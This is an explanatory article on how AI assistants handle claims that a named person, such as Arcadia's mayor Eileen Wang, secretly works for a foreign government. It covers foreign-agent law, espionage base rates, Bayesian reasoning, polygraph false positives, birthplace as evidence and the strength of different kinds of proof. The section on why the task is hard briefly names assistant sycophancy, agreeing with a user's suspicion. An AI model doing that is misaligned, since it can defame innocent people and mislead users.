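# How AI assistants should handle claims that a named person is a covert foreign agent

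## What does it mean to call someone a covert foreign agent?

A covert foreign agent is a person who secretly acts under the direction or control of a foreign government. Some steal secrets, and others try to sway opinion or policy. Real agents are occasionally prosecuted, which is partly why people come to suspect a politician or a neighbour. Some people now take their suspicions to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which then has to respond to a claim about a named person who is not there to reply.

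In Arcadia, a city of about 53,000 people near Los Angeles, the right answer to a user who asked "Is my city councillor working for China?" changed within a few months. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Yaoning "Mike" Sun, the former fiancé and campaign treasurer of Mayor Eileen Wang, to four years in prison for acting as an illegal agent of the People's Republic of China. A week later CBS News, in *Convicted Chinese spy tied to Southern California mayor*, reported that Wang "has not been accused of any wrongdoing". Prosecutors announced the same charge against her on 11 May, and she pleaded guilty on 29 May, according to ABC News' *In a California Chinese enclave, a mayor's guilty plea stokes fears* (2026). An assistant that called Wang an agent in February would have gone beyond anything officials had alleged, but by June an answer that repeated the CBS report would have been badly out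 of date.

Wang's plea does not quite answer the user's question, because she admitted to working for Chinese officials before she took office. Her plea agreement covers late 2020 through 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *Arcadia Mayor Federally Charged with Acting as Illegal Agent*, and voters elected her to the council only in November 2022.

### Five things the question can mean

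"Working for China" might describe a spy who passes secrets, an agent of influence, a paid lobbyist who has not declared the client, an unwitting helper, or someone who merely agrees with the Chinese government. These people differ in whether a foreign government directs them, whether the tie is secret, whether they know about it, and whether they are paid.

| Meaning | Direction or control | Secrecy | Knowledge | Payment |
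|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy who passes secrets | Usually | Yes | Yes | Common, not necessary |
| Agent of influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Common, not necessary |
| Paid, undeclared lobbyist | Yes, though a request can be enough | Yes, at least towards the authorities | Yes | Yes |
| Unwitting helper | Steering from behind a false front | Yes, even from the helper | No | Possible |
| Person who agrees | No | No | No tie to know of | No |

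A person can spy for a foreign government without being paid. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, passed secrets to Cuba for about sixteen years because she objected to American policy in Latin America, and she took no money beyond expenses. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit espionage in 2002 and spent more than twenty years in prison. She was a spy because she knowingly gave secrets to a foreign intelligence service. Most city councillors have no such secrets, so a user who asks whether one is a foreign agent probably means something other than passing secrets.

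The more likely worry is an agent of influence, a covert foreign agent whose task is to sway opinion or policy. Wang's admissions fit that description closely. She and Sun ran U.S. News Center, a website that looked like a local news source for Chinese Americans, and posted articles there on instructions from Chinese officials. According to the Department of Justice, an official sent an essay denying genocide in Xinjiang to a group chat in June 2021, and Wang posted it on her site within minutes and sent back the link. Later that year she edited an article at an official's request, reported that it had 15,128 views, and replied "Thank you leader" when the official praised her.

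A conviction can prove much less than the popular label implies, as a British case shows. Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament, took about £40,000 from a pro-Russian politician in Ukraine in 2018 and 2019 for speeches, motions and help with media access, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Former UKIP MEP jailed for taking bribes*. Detectives found messages about "Xmas gifts" and "postcards", and some of Gill's public statements copied the politician's scripts almost word for word, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Former MEP jailed after accepting bribes to make pro-Russian statements*. Gill pleaded guilty to eight counts of bribery, and in November 2025 a judge sentenced him to ten and a half years. The conviction supports saying that Gill took bribes to make pro-Russian statements, but not that he was a Russian spy, because the prosecution had to prove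 corrupt payments and did not have to prove that he worked for the Russian state or passed it any secrets.

A paid, undeclared lobbyist may do lawful work but commit an offence by hiding the client. Billy Carter, the brother of President Jimmy Carter, took $220,000 from Libya and repeatedly lobbied American officials. He may well have wanted better relations with Libya anyway, but Philip Heymann, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told the Senate that by taking the money Carter had crossed the line between independent conduct and conduct as an agent. Carter registered as a foreign agent in 1980. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted the former congressman David Rivera of secretly lobbying for Venezuela under a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of its state oil company, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Congressman and Lobbyist Convicted of Acting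 as Unregistered Agents*. Bloomberg Government's *Former GOP Congressman Convicted in Venezuela Lobbying Case* (2026) reports that Rivera plans to appeal.

An unwitting helper serves a foreign government's aims without knowing of its involvement. In 2016 employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed online as American activists. For a rally in Florida, they paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to play Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform. Special counsel Robert Mueller charged the company and thirteen Russians in 2018, but he did not allege in the indictment that any American knowingly took part. None of the thirteen has stood trial. A Senate committee later concluded that the company had acted at the Kremlin's direction. The helpers took money and did what Russia wanted, but it would still be false to call them Russian agents. The word "asset"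 is ambiguous on this point because it can mean anyone an intelligence service finds useful, whether or not the person knows it.

Wang's lawyers have hinted at this in a statement about her "trust and love for apparently the wrong person". But in her plea, she admits to dealing with the officials herself.

The last case is a person who simply agrees with a foreign government or group. In 1950 the writer W. E. B. Du Bois chaired the Peace Information Center, which gathered more than 2.5 million American signatures for an appeal to ban atomic weapons. The appeal had originated with a peace committee abroad, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson called it a Soviet propaganda trick. According to Bunk, a history site, Du Bois answered that the centre existed to inform Americans about peace and that he was speaking for himself as an American. Prosecutors charged him and four colleagues with failing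 to register as foreign agents. At the trial, according to the specialist website FARA.us, prosecutors argued that the foreign body need not have known of the relationship. The National Guardian's *DuBois and 4 go free; judge throws charges out* (1951) reported that the judge acquitted all five as soon as the government rested, without sending the case to the jury. The Justice Department later maintained that he had relied on an outdated definition of "agent". By then the centre had closed, and newspapers had widely portrayed its officers as Soviet sympathisers.

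Congress tightened the definition in 1966, and the Department of Justice now interprets it in a way that would have helped Du Bois. Under its May 2020 guidance, *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, a person does not become an agent by holding views that favour a foreign country or by being open to a foreign government's arguments. The foreign side must have some authority over the person, or the person must feel some obligation to it. A "request" counts if it falls "somewhere between a command and a plea". Officials consider whether the government singled the person out, how specific the instruction was, whether money or a threat accompanied it, and what else the person stood to gain. An importer who campaigns against tariffs on Chinese goods has an obvious motive of his own, but it is harder to see why he would care how people talk about Tibetan monks unless Beijing might reward or punish him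 for it.

### What the laws punish

None of the main laws exactly matches what people usually mean by "covert foreign agent". The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, or FARA, requires people who do political, publicity or fundraising work in the United States, or who lobby its officials, on behalf of a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department, which publishes the filings. A wilful failure to register carries up to five years in prison, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Someone listed in the register is therefore a declared agent rather than a covert one.

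A foreign principal can be a political party, a company or a private person abroad, as well as a government. Dale Bendler, a CIA contractor, secretly consulted for a lobbying firm with foreign clients, one of whom was under investigation abroad. He pleaded guilty in 2025, went to prison for a year and agreed to register, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). He was charged under section 219 of the federal criminal code, which bars federal officials, but not city councillors, from acting as agents of foreign principals.

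Wang and Sun pleaded guilty under a different provision, 18 U.S.C. 951, which comes closest to what people usually mean by the accusation. It covers anyone who agrees to work in the United States under the "direction or control" of a foreign government or official, and does so without first notifying the Attorney General. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The text in the Department of Justice's *FARA Related Statutes* exempts diplomats and, in most cases, people engaged in legal commercial transactions. According to lawyers at Arnold & Porter (2022), FARA leaves the underlying conduct legal but requires disclosure, while section 951 directly prohibits undisclosed action for a foreign government. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant passed on secrets or knew of the duty to notify, but they do have to show an agreement, so the law does not cover people who help unwittingly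 or merely sympathise with a foreign government.

The espionage statutes cover a narrower subject and carry much harsher penalties. The main ones, 18 U.S.C. 793 and 794, concern information about national defence. Passing it to a foreign government, with intent or reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help the other country, can bring life imprisonment and in some circumstances death. Calling somebody convicted under section 951 a "spy", as the CBS headline about Sun did, makes the offence sound as serious as these crimes, although section 951 does not require any espionage.

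Britain rewrote its law in the National Security Act 2023. The act punishes disclosing protected information for a foreign power with up to life imprisonment, and it created offences of assisting a foreign intelligence service and of foreign interference, each with a maximum of fourteen years. It sets a lower bar for knowledge than section 951 does. Many of its offences require only that the person ought reasonably to have known that the conduct was for a foreign power, so a defendant who chose not to ask questions may be guilty where one who was truly deceived is not. The separate Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which opened in July 2025, requires people to register arrangements in which any foreign power directs them to carry out political influence work in the United Kingdom. For specified countries, initially Russia and Iran, it covers nearly all activity under the state's direction.

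Whether anyone faces a charge also depends on policy. In a February 2025 memo, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal cases under FARA and section 951 to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage". That July, prosecutors cited the memo when they moved to drop the foreign-agent allegations against Representative Henry Cuellar, who had denied wrongdoing. President Trump later pardoned him before trial on the remaining charges, and no jury ever weighed the foreign-agent allegations. Mayer Brown stresses that enforcement did not stop. The Department of Justice's *American Citizen who Worked as an Agent for the PRC Sentenced* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge sentenced Thomas Pauken II, an American who had lived and worked in China, to two years for acting as a foreign government's agent. Still, an assistant could be wrong to treat the lack of a charge as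 a finding of innocence, since it may reflect a decision about enforcement priorities.

### Russia's "foreign agents"

"Foreign agent" has a different meaning in Russian law. The country's 2012 foreign-agent law first covered organisations that took foreign money and engaged in what officials considered political activity. Parliament later extended it to media outlets and individuals. Since December 2022, the Justice Ministry has been able to list anyone it considers to be "under foreign influence", and the statute counts persuasion as a form of influence. Foreign funding is no longer necessary, nor is an order or an agreement. Under American guidance, persuasion alone does not make someone an agent.

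The status is not covert, since the ministry publishes the names and the people listed must attach the label to what they publish. Many of them criticize the government. Memorial, a human rights group that documented Soviet repression, was on the register when Russia's Supreme Court ordered its closure in December 2021 for breaking the labelling rules. It shared the Nobel Peace Prize the next year. If a user asks whether a certain Russian journalist "is a foreign agent", an assistant can truthfully reply that the ministry lists the journalist as one. It should add that the listing does not show that the journalist secretly works for anyone, because a bare "yes" would turn the government's label into an accusation of spying.

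### Why an assistant finds this hard

Detectives stopped Gill at Manchester airport, seized his phone and searched his home, and the FBI helped them prove who had sent the messages. An assistant can do none of this and has only public information. Before May 2026, the public evidence about Wang was largely a website with articles favourable to Beijing. A sincere admirer of the Chinese government could have run the same site, and the evidence that distinguished Wang from such a person was in a private group chat.

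An assistant also talks to a very large number of people, so a habit of answering badly affects many conversations. If it tends to confirm these claims, it will accuse innocent people, and the suspicion can spread to others who resemble them. Arcadia's acting mayor, Paul Cheng, warned after Wang's case against letting people "paint entire communities with one brush". If the assistant always denies the claims or refuses to discuss them, it will dismiss true suspicions and withhold convictions on the public record that voters have a right to know about.

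The base rate of covert foreign agents among councillors, meaning the share of councillors who are agents, is very low. Even a fairly good test will therefore produce many false positives, innocent people whom it marks as guilty. An assistant that gives a probability also needs to be calibrated, meaning that if it says "10 per cent" about a hundred different people, about ten of them should turn out to be agents. Hardly anyone can check this, because the activity is secret.

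Someone who asks whether a councillor works for China often suspects it already, and assistants are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. If the assistant agrees and the claim is false, it may defame the councillor, who may never learn of the conversation. Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to someone else, that damages a person's reputation.

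## How common are covert foreign agents, and how much should that count?

Nobody knows how many covert foreign agents work in any country. Researchers can count the ones governments have caught, but they have to guess about the rest. For the United States, plausible guesses for the base rate range from about 1 person in a million to 1 in several thousand. Even at the high end, an accusation against someone picked at random would almost certainly be false.

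### Counting the people governments catch

The longest-running American count comes from the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center. Its fourth report, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), lists 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, or about three a year. Herbig worked from press accounts, biographies and other published sources and did not require a conviction. She included people who defected, killed themselves before trial or received immunity if there was clear evidence against them. She also included people who bargained the charge down to something like mishandling documents.

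For a question about a city councillor, this list is too broad because it includes people who leaked secrets to the press. It is also too narrow, because it leaves out foreign citizens and covers unregistered foreign agents only if they gathered information and passed it on or meant to. Eileen Wang, who posted articles for Chinese officials, would probably not have qualified.

Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, counted much more broadly and found 1,485 spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019. He calculated a rate of about one spy a year for every 6.5 million people in the country, including arriving visitors. His summary for Cato describes all 1,485 as convicted, but the study also counts people awaiting trial, fugitives and suspects who killed themselves.

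Most of these people were not covert foreign agents in any ordinary sense. More than half, 815, had broken the Arms Export Control Act, and 281 of those had supplied buyers in Mexico who were probably cartel members or other criminals. Nowrasteh included the arms cases because he could not separate the smugglers from the spies without making arbitrary choices. Without those cases, 670 people remain, or 1 in 14.4 million a year, and 396 of them were commercial cases, such as employees who stole trade secrets to start a business. Acting as an agent of a foreign government was the most serious charge for only 72 of the 1,485, or about 1 in 134 million a year. That figure is too low because prosecutors charged some real agents with more serious crimes. The number of covert foreign agents in the database is probably between 72 and a few hundred.

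Neither count reaches the 2020s. For Europe, the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) published a study in 2026 of 70 people convicted of espionage in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024. The researchers used open sources and interviewed prosecutors and journalists, according to Nordic Defence Sector, a trade news site. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that 47 of the 70 had links to Russia. The agency's previous study covered 62 people between 2010 and 2021, 42 of whom had been convicted, according to FOI (2022). The two totals do not show a trend, because the earlier study included people without convictions and looked only at infiltration and insider spying.

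Recent American figures are harder to interpret. FBI Director Kash Patel said arrests of North Korean, Chinese and Russian spies rose by 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to SC Media's *Arrests of adversarial nation-state spies escalate, FBI director says*. Former agents told The Bulwark that the bureau had moved counterintelligence specialists to immigration work and limited its investigations of unregistered foreign agents. Both accounts could be true. Arrests can rise because there are more spies, because the FBI is trying harder, or because it has decided to arrest people it would previously have watched.

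### Why the counts follow enforcement

Estonia shows how much the number of spies convicted depends on a country's efforts to catch them. *Russia's Espionage in Estonia* (2019), from the Tallinn think tank ICDS, reports that Estonian courts had convicted 20 Russian spies in the decade or so to late 2019, while much larger NATO countries had convicted very few. In a country of 1.3 million people, that is roughly one conviction per 700,000 people a year, about nine times Nowrasteh's broadest American rate. Estonia borders Russia and no doubt attracts more spies than most places, but ICDS also credits its laws, skilled investigators and willingness to prosecute. *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* (Fitzwilliam, 2024) likewise describes the Baltic states and Finland as bolder than their neighbours. Yet even in Estonia, Viacheslav Morozov, a politics professor at the country's leading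 university, had spied for Moscow for 14 years before a court convicted him in 2024.

The number of convictions in Russia probably reflects the government's conduct more than the number of spies. Courts there handed down 186 sentences between July and September 2026 for treason, espionage, helping an enemy or "confidential cooperation" with foreigners, according to BlackSeaNews' *Два приговора в день* ("Two sentences a day"). An assistant that treated those sentences as a measure of how many Russians secretly work for foreign governments would be assuming that the prosecutors' accusations were true.

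The real rate can also change quickly. Ron Crissy (2026), in *גרפיטי, חיסולים ובן 72 על אדמת איראן*, reported for the news site ynet that Iranian intelligence got dozens of people in Israel to work for it within two years. They ranged from a 13-year-old who did not understand what he was doing to a 72-year-old man who had been to Iran, and some only sprayed graffiti. An American average from the 1990s and 2000s would be a poor guide to Israel in 2026.

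In every country, the known cases leave out agents who haven't been caught. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for thirty years before the FBI arrested them in 2009, and both pleaded guilty. Any earlier count would have missed them. Spying is also hard to prove. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence studies at the Norwegian Defence University College, told Science Norway that many countries still have laws from a time when police almost had to catch a spy red-handed, and that encrypted apps now make contacts nearly impossible to trace. Governments sometimes warn or deport a spy instead of prosecuting, especially when the spy works for a friendly country. Nowrasteh doubts that the American government hides many cases this way, because the Justice Department likes to announce its successes.

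The lists also include people who should not be on them. In 2008 a former senior FBI official gave Congress a table of foreign agents arrested since 2000. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the table wrongly included two former officials of a pro-Israel lobbying group. Prosecutors had charged them over leaked information, not as foreign agents, and dropped the case in 2009. Investigations are an even worse guide than arrests to the number of agents. Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, said that in 2022 the bureau had over 2,000 investigations into Chinese theft of information and technology and opened a new one about every twelve hours (cited in House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). That rate is about 730 a year, whereas Nowrasteh found 276 people who had spied for China in thirty years. Many of the investigations concerned hackers abroad or ended without charges.

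### From arrests to active agents

A yearly rate of arrests is not the share of people who are agents now. An agent who works for ten years appears in the arrest figures once at most, but is there to be suspected in all ten years. Suppose that the number of agents stays steady, that an average agent serves *T* years, and that the authorities eventually catch a fraction *c* of them. If they catch *r* agents a year for each person in the country, then *r*/*c* new agents must start each year, and the share of people active at any moment is

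share active = *r* × *T* / *c*

If agents serve for ten years and one in ten is caught, multiplying Nowrasteh's broadest rate of 1 in 6.5 million by 100 gives 1 in 65,000. Both assumptions are illustrations, and no study establishes either. Careers vary enormously in length. The authorities stopped a quarter of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group, who began after 1989, before they had passed anything on, while the Myerses lasted three decades. The fraction caught is even harder to estimate, because measuring it would require counting the agents who got away.

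The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If the authorities catch only one agent in a hundred, the share rises to 1 in 6,500. Counting only the 72 people whose main offence was acting as a foreign agent lowers it to about 1 in 1.3 million. An assistant that quotes a base rate should treat it as a very uncertain order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Choosing the right group

Some people are much more likely to be agents than the average resident. Of the 67 Americans in Herbig's most recent group, 37 held a security clearance when they began spying. Roughly four million Americans hold clearances, so each year about 1 in 3 million clearance holders began spying and were later identified, compared with about 1 in 250 million other Americans. Some of this gap reflects closer monitoring of clearance holders, and some reflects what Herbig was counting, because people with access to secrets have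 more to pass on.

But about 43 per cent of the recent group had no clearance, and their jobs included taekwondo instructor, truck driver and pizza parlour clerk. Many were accomplices of someone with access, and others passed on unclassified information. John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman who pleaded guilty to acting as an agent of North Korea, sent his handlers publicly available material.

The rate among elected politicians is hard to estimate. Herbig sorts spies into military personnel, civil servants, contractors and people with unrelated jobs, and gives no separate figure for politicians. A foreign government has more to gain from recruiting a senator than a shopkeeper, so it may well try harder to do so. The starting estimate for a senior official might therefore be 1 in 1,000, but that number is also only an illustration. The estimate for a councillor in a small city would presumably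 fall between those for a senator and a shopkeeper.

Choosing a narrow group can also lead an assistant to count the same fact twice. If it starts from 1 in 1,000 because the official has business partners in China, it should not raise the probability again because of those partners. A user's question puts the person in a riskier group only if people are more likely to ask about an agent than about an innocent person. They may be, but they also ask about politicians they dislike and neighbours with foreign accents, so the effect is probably weak.

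### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a base rate with evidence. Let *A* mean that the person is an agent and *E* that some piece of evidence has turned up. The probability that the person is an agent, given the evidence, is

P(*A* | *E*) = P(*E* | *A*) × P(*A*) / P(*E*)

and the probability that the person is not an agent is

P(not *A* | *E*) = P(*E* | not *A*) × P(not *A*) / P(*E*)

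Dividing the top line by the bottom one removes P(*E*), which is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, and leaves

P(*A* | *E*) / P(not *A* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | not *A*)] × [P(*A*) / P(not *A*)]

The last bracket is the odds before the evidence. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence appears when the accusation is true than when it is false. Multiplying the two gives the new odds. The probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

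Most people would consider evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 damning. With a base rate of 1 in 65,000, the odds start at 1 to 64,999. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of about 1 to 650, so the person is still almost certainly innocent. For an official who starts at 1 in 1,000, the same evidence gives odds of 100 to 999, or a probability of about 9 per cent.

| Base rate | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 |
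|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 13,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 650 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |

A hypothetical city of 65,000 people, slightly larger than Arcadia, has one agent in it. If a type of evidence always turns up for agents and also turns up for 1 in 100 innocent people, it will point to the agent and about 650 others, and can't be used to tell which of them is the agent.

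The base rate matters less as the evidence gets stronger. An agent is so much more likely than a non-agent to plead guilty, as Wang did, that starting from 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million hardly changes the conclusion. The base rate matters most when an assistant has only a few suggestive public facts and no confession, which is the usual case. A tenfold error in the base rate changes the odds by a factor of ten, and in these cases an honest answer has to allow for that.

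### What happened to the loyal employees

The best-known illustration of the problem comes from polygraph tests, which measure heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. The US Department of Energy used them to look for spies in its laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the results if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which was higher than the research gave any reason to expect. The examiners could choose a sensitive setting to catch most of the spies or a strict one to avoid flagging most of the innocent employees.

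| Result | Sensitive setting: spies | Sensitive setting: loyal employees | Strict setting: spies | Strict setting: loyal employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |

On the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail and 8 of them are spies, so a person who fails has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. On the strict setting, that chance rises to about 1 in 20, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Passing on the strict setting is almost no evidence of loyalty, because it lowers the probability of being a spy only from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent.

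A failure has a likelihood ratio of about 5 on the sensitive setting and about 51 on the strict one. By Bayes' rule, a failure raises the odds that someone is a spy from 1 to 999 to only about 1 to 200 on the sensitive setting and 1 to 20 on the strict one. The rate of spies in this example's laboratories is also 65 times the illustrative rate for all residents. Among 65,000 ordinary people, one of them an agent, the sensitive setting would fail about 10,400 innocent people.

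The council concluded that the test was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. An agency that used it anyway might have to "stall or sacrifice the careers" of many loyal people to improve its chance of catching a spy. Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a better test for patients who test positive. The council found no such second test for spies. It recommended that agencies treat a failed test, at most, as a reason to investigate further, which an assistant cannot do.

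### Birthplace and ethnicity as evidence

People born in China made up 12.4 per cent of the spies in Nowrasteh's data, about 16 times their share of the population. If we treat that as a likelihood ratio of 16, learning that a councillor was born in China would raise the illustrative probability from 1 in 65,000 to about 1 in 4,000.

Officials have reasons to take nationality seriously. A 2025 report by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center described Chinese intelligence services recruiting students at American universities, according to The Washington Times (2025). If a foreign service approaches its own citizens abroad, and may be able to threaten their families at home, then officials who ignore nationality discard relevant information. *Espionage 101* (Fishman, 2025), published by the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, goes much further. Its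 title refers to "600,000 Chinese Communist Party Spies", using the number of students President Trump had said he would admit.

The arithmetic does not support that title. Fishman puts the number of Chinese students in the United States in 2023/24 at 277,398. At Nowrasteh's rate for people born in China, about 1 in 404,000 a year, a group that size would include less than one identified spy a year. Multiplying by 100, as before, suggests about 70 active spies at a time and more than 277,000 students who are not spying for anyone. Most of the 70 would probably be after commercial technology, as were two-thirds of the Chinese-born people in the database. In *Students, Spies, and Self-Inflicted Wounds* (2025), Feinberg, a former FBI agent, calls it short-sighted to limit foreign students in the name of national security. Based on a cost-benefit analysis, Nowrasteh opposes a ban on Chinese immigration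 and travel but supports continuing to exclude individuals who pose a threat.

The factor of 16 is also less reliable than it looks. Nowrasteh identified 17 Chinese-born spies between 1990 and 2003 and 167 between 2004 and 2019. Some of that increase may be real, but he warns that investigators find spies where they look for them, and in 2018 the Justice Department began a programme aimed at China. The figure is also based on birthplace, so it is weak evidence about ethnicity. Ethnically Chinese people born in the United States were about 1.1 per cent of the population and 0.9 per cent of the American-born spies. Those five spies are too few to prove much, but the comparison gives no support for suspecting someone because of a Chinese surname. Of the 276 people who spied for China, 65 were born in the United States, and 58 of those were white.

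A subtler mistake is to count birthplace twice when combining it with other evidence. Regular trips to China, friends at the consulate and a liking for Chinese state television might be unusual in a councillor from Ohio. They are common among immigrants from China, and nearly all the immigrants who have them are innocent, so the same facts have a much lower likelihood ratio for an immigrant. Someone makes this mistake if they multiply the odds by 16 for birthplace and then give the trips the same weight as they would for an Ohioan.

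Birthplace makes the most difference in borderline cases. An official who starts at 1 in 1,000 and faces evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 has, as above, a 9 per cent chance of being an agent. Multiplying the odds by a further 16 for birthplace raises the chance to 62 per cent. If two officials had done exactly the same things, an assistant could therefore call one probably innocent and the other probably guilty because of where they were born. Although probabilities are supposed to use all the information available, this factor is far too weak a basis for changing a "probably not" to a "probably". It comes from a database made up mostly of arms smugglers and thieves of trade secrets, and nobody has measured it among elected officials.

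The moral objection would remain even if the number were right. People don't choose their birthplace, and they can't refute it or explain it away. The mistakes would also fall repeatedly on the same innocent people, whenever a user asked about any of them. Suspicion can also produce what looks like evidence. The National Research Council noted that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the bodily reactions that polygraph examiners associate with lying.

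During the Second World War the American government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, because it considered their ancestry a security risk. In 1983 a federal commission found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by a Japanese American or a resident Japanese alien on the West Coast.

American law restricts this kind of inference but does not ban it everywhere. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that Border Patrol officers could consider apparent Mexican ancestry as one factor in deciding to stop a car, but could not stop it for that reason alone. That rule binds the government, not a private company's assistant. Civil rights law, however, generally forbids private employers to treat workers worse because of their national origin, with an exception for some jobs that require a security clearance. If a manager asks an assistant whether a Chinese-born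 engineer is a spy, then takes the engineer off a project because of an answer that relied on birthplace, the manager could be breaking the law. Evidence about conduct avoids this problem, because a message in which an official agrees to follow a foreign government's orders is equally incriminating wherever the official was born.

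## Which evidence should change an assistant's mind, and by how much?

A guilty plea should change an assistant's mind almost completely, while a politician's opinions should hardly change it. Most evidence users bring falls between the two. The table ranks the common kinds, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction or guilty plea | The person committed a specific offence | The offence may be narrower than the popular label, and courts sometimes err |
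| Criminal charge | Prosecutors think they can prove an offence | They may have misread the evidence or the law |
| Sanction or public warning by a security service | Officials with secret information suspect the person | The standard of proof is lower and the person has little chance to answer |
| Declassified assessment | What intelligence analysts concluded, and sometimes why | Genuine intelligence may point to the wrong person |
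| Investigative reporting with documents | Particular payments, messages or meetings took place | Documents can be forged, incomplete or boastful |
| Anonymous allegation | Somebody made the claim | The source may be mistaken, malicious or invented |
| Inference from travel, contacts, money or opinions | The person had an opportunity or a sympathy | Many innocent people look the same |

The order is only a rough guide. A bank record that a newspaper has authenticated can prove more than a vague official warning, and a conviction belongs at the top only where courts are free to acquit.

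Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for these kinds of evidence, but the base rate shows how high they would have to be. With the illustrative prior probability of 1 in 1,000 for a senior official, evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to make guilt as likely as innocence, and about 100,000 to make it 99 per cent likely. A guilty plea to acting as a foreign agent is easily strong enough, but trips abroad, foreign friends and sympathetic speeches are far too weak.

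### Convictions and guilty pleas

Victor Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia, worked for Cuban intelligence from 1973 until the FBI arrested him in 2023. In meetings with an undercover agent posing as his new Cuban contact, Rocha called the United States "the enemy" and described his work as "more than a grand slam". He pleaded guilty to acting as an agent of a foreign government and to a related conspiracy, and a judge gave him the maximum sentence of 15 years, according to the Justice Department.

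An assistant can therefore state as fact that Rocha was a Cuban agent. It cannot say as confidently what he gave Cuba, because his plea averted a trial. *Prosecutors aim to strip U.S. citizenship from diplomat-turned-spy* (Goodman and Mustian, 2026) reports that officials spent months debriefing him in prison, but that it is unclear what they learned. It also reports that the government sued in May 2026 to revoke his citizenship.

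The trial of Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor, showed the public what strong evidence of spying looks like. Jurors saw his messages to a Chinese intelligence officer he called "Big Brother Andy", along with handwritten receipts he had sent to get paid. He had sold the officer about 60 technical manuals, among other material, and received more than $12,000 over 18 months. Before he started, he told a friend in the Navy that the approach was obviously espionage, and after his arrest he also called it espionage to the FBI. The jury convicted him of six crimes in August 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison in January 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*.

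The same jury acquitted Wei of naturalization fraud. Prosecutors had argued that he lied to immigration officials by saying he had committed no crime, according to Liman and Beck, who reviewed recent espionage cases for the news site Court Watch. An assistant may call Wei a convicted spy, but it should not add that he obtained his citizenship by fraud.

Nathan Gill's bribery conviction was narrow. In her sentencing remarks in *R v Nathan Gill* (2025), the Central Criminal Court judge noted that the charges concerned his agreement to accept money, "rather than the content of parliamentary and other utterances". She did, however, identify Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician close to Vladimir Putin, as the ultimate source of the requests and the cash. *The Nathan Gill Case*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the affair as a blurring of corruption and foreign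 interference. That is a reasonable reading of what Gill did, but an assistant should keep it separate from the eight counts he admitted.

### Criminal charges

When prosecutors charged Rocha, they noted that a criminal complaint "is merely an allegation". In most federal cases the allegation holds up. About 90 per cent of federal defendants pleaded guilty in the year to September 2022, according to the Pew Research Center, while 8 per cent had their cases dismissed and fewer than 1 per cent were acquitted at trial. An assistant that relied on those averages would have badly misjudged a group of scientists whom the Justice Department charged under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022.

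In 2018, the FBI began investigating Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, on a suspicion of economic espionage that turned out to be baseless. Prosecutors eventually charged him with hiding a part-time job at a Beijing university from NASA, which is not allowed to fund collaborations with China. At his trial, the FBI admitted that it had watched him for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*.

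A judge acquitted Hu in September 2021 after the jury could not agree (Thomas, 2021, *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*). The evidence had looked incriminating at first because Hu had contracts with the Beijing university worth about $4,700 for each month he worked, and he had left the job off his CV and his university's disclosure forms. But one form gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what to declare, and Hu had openly told his NASA contacts about his work with Chinese institutions. Staff at NASA's laboratory and his own university then deleted references to this work from the funding application. The lead FBI agent acknowledged knowing little about research grants or university conflict-of-interest rules.

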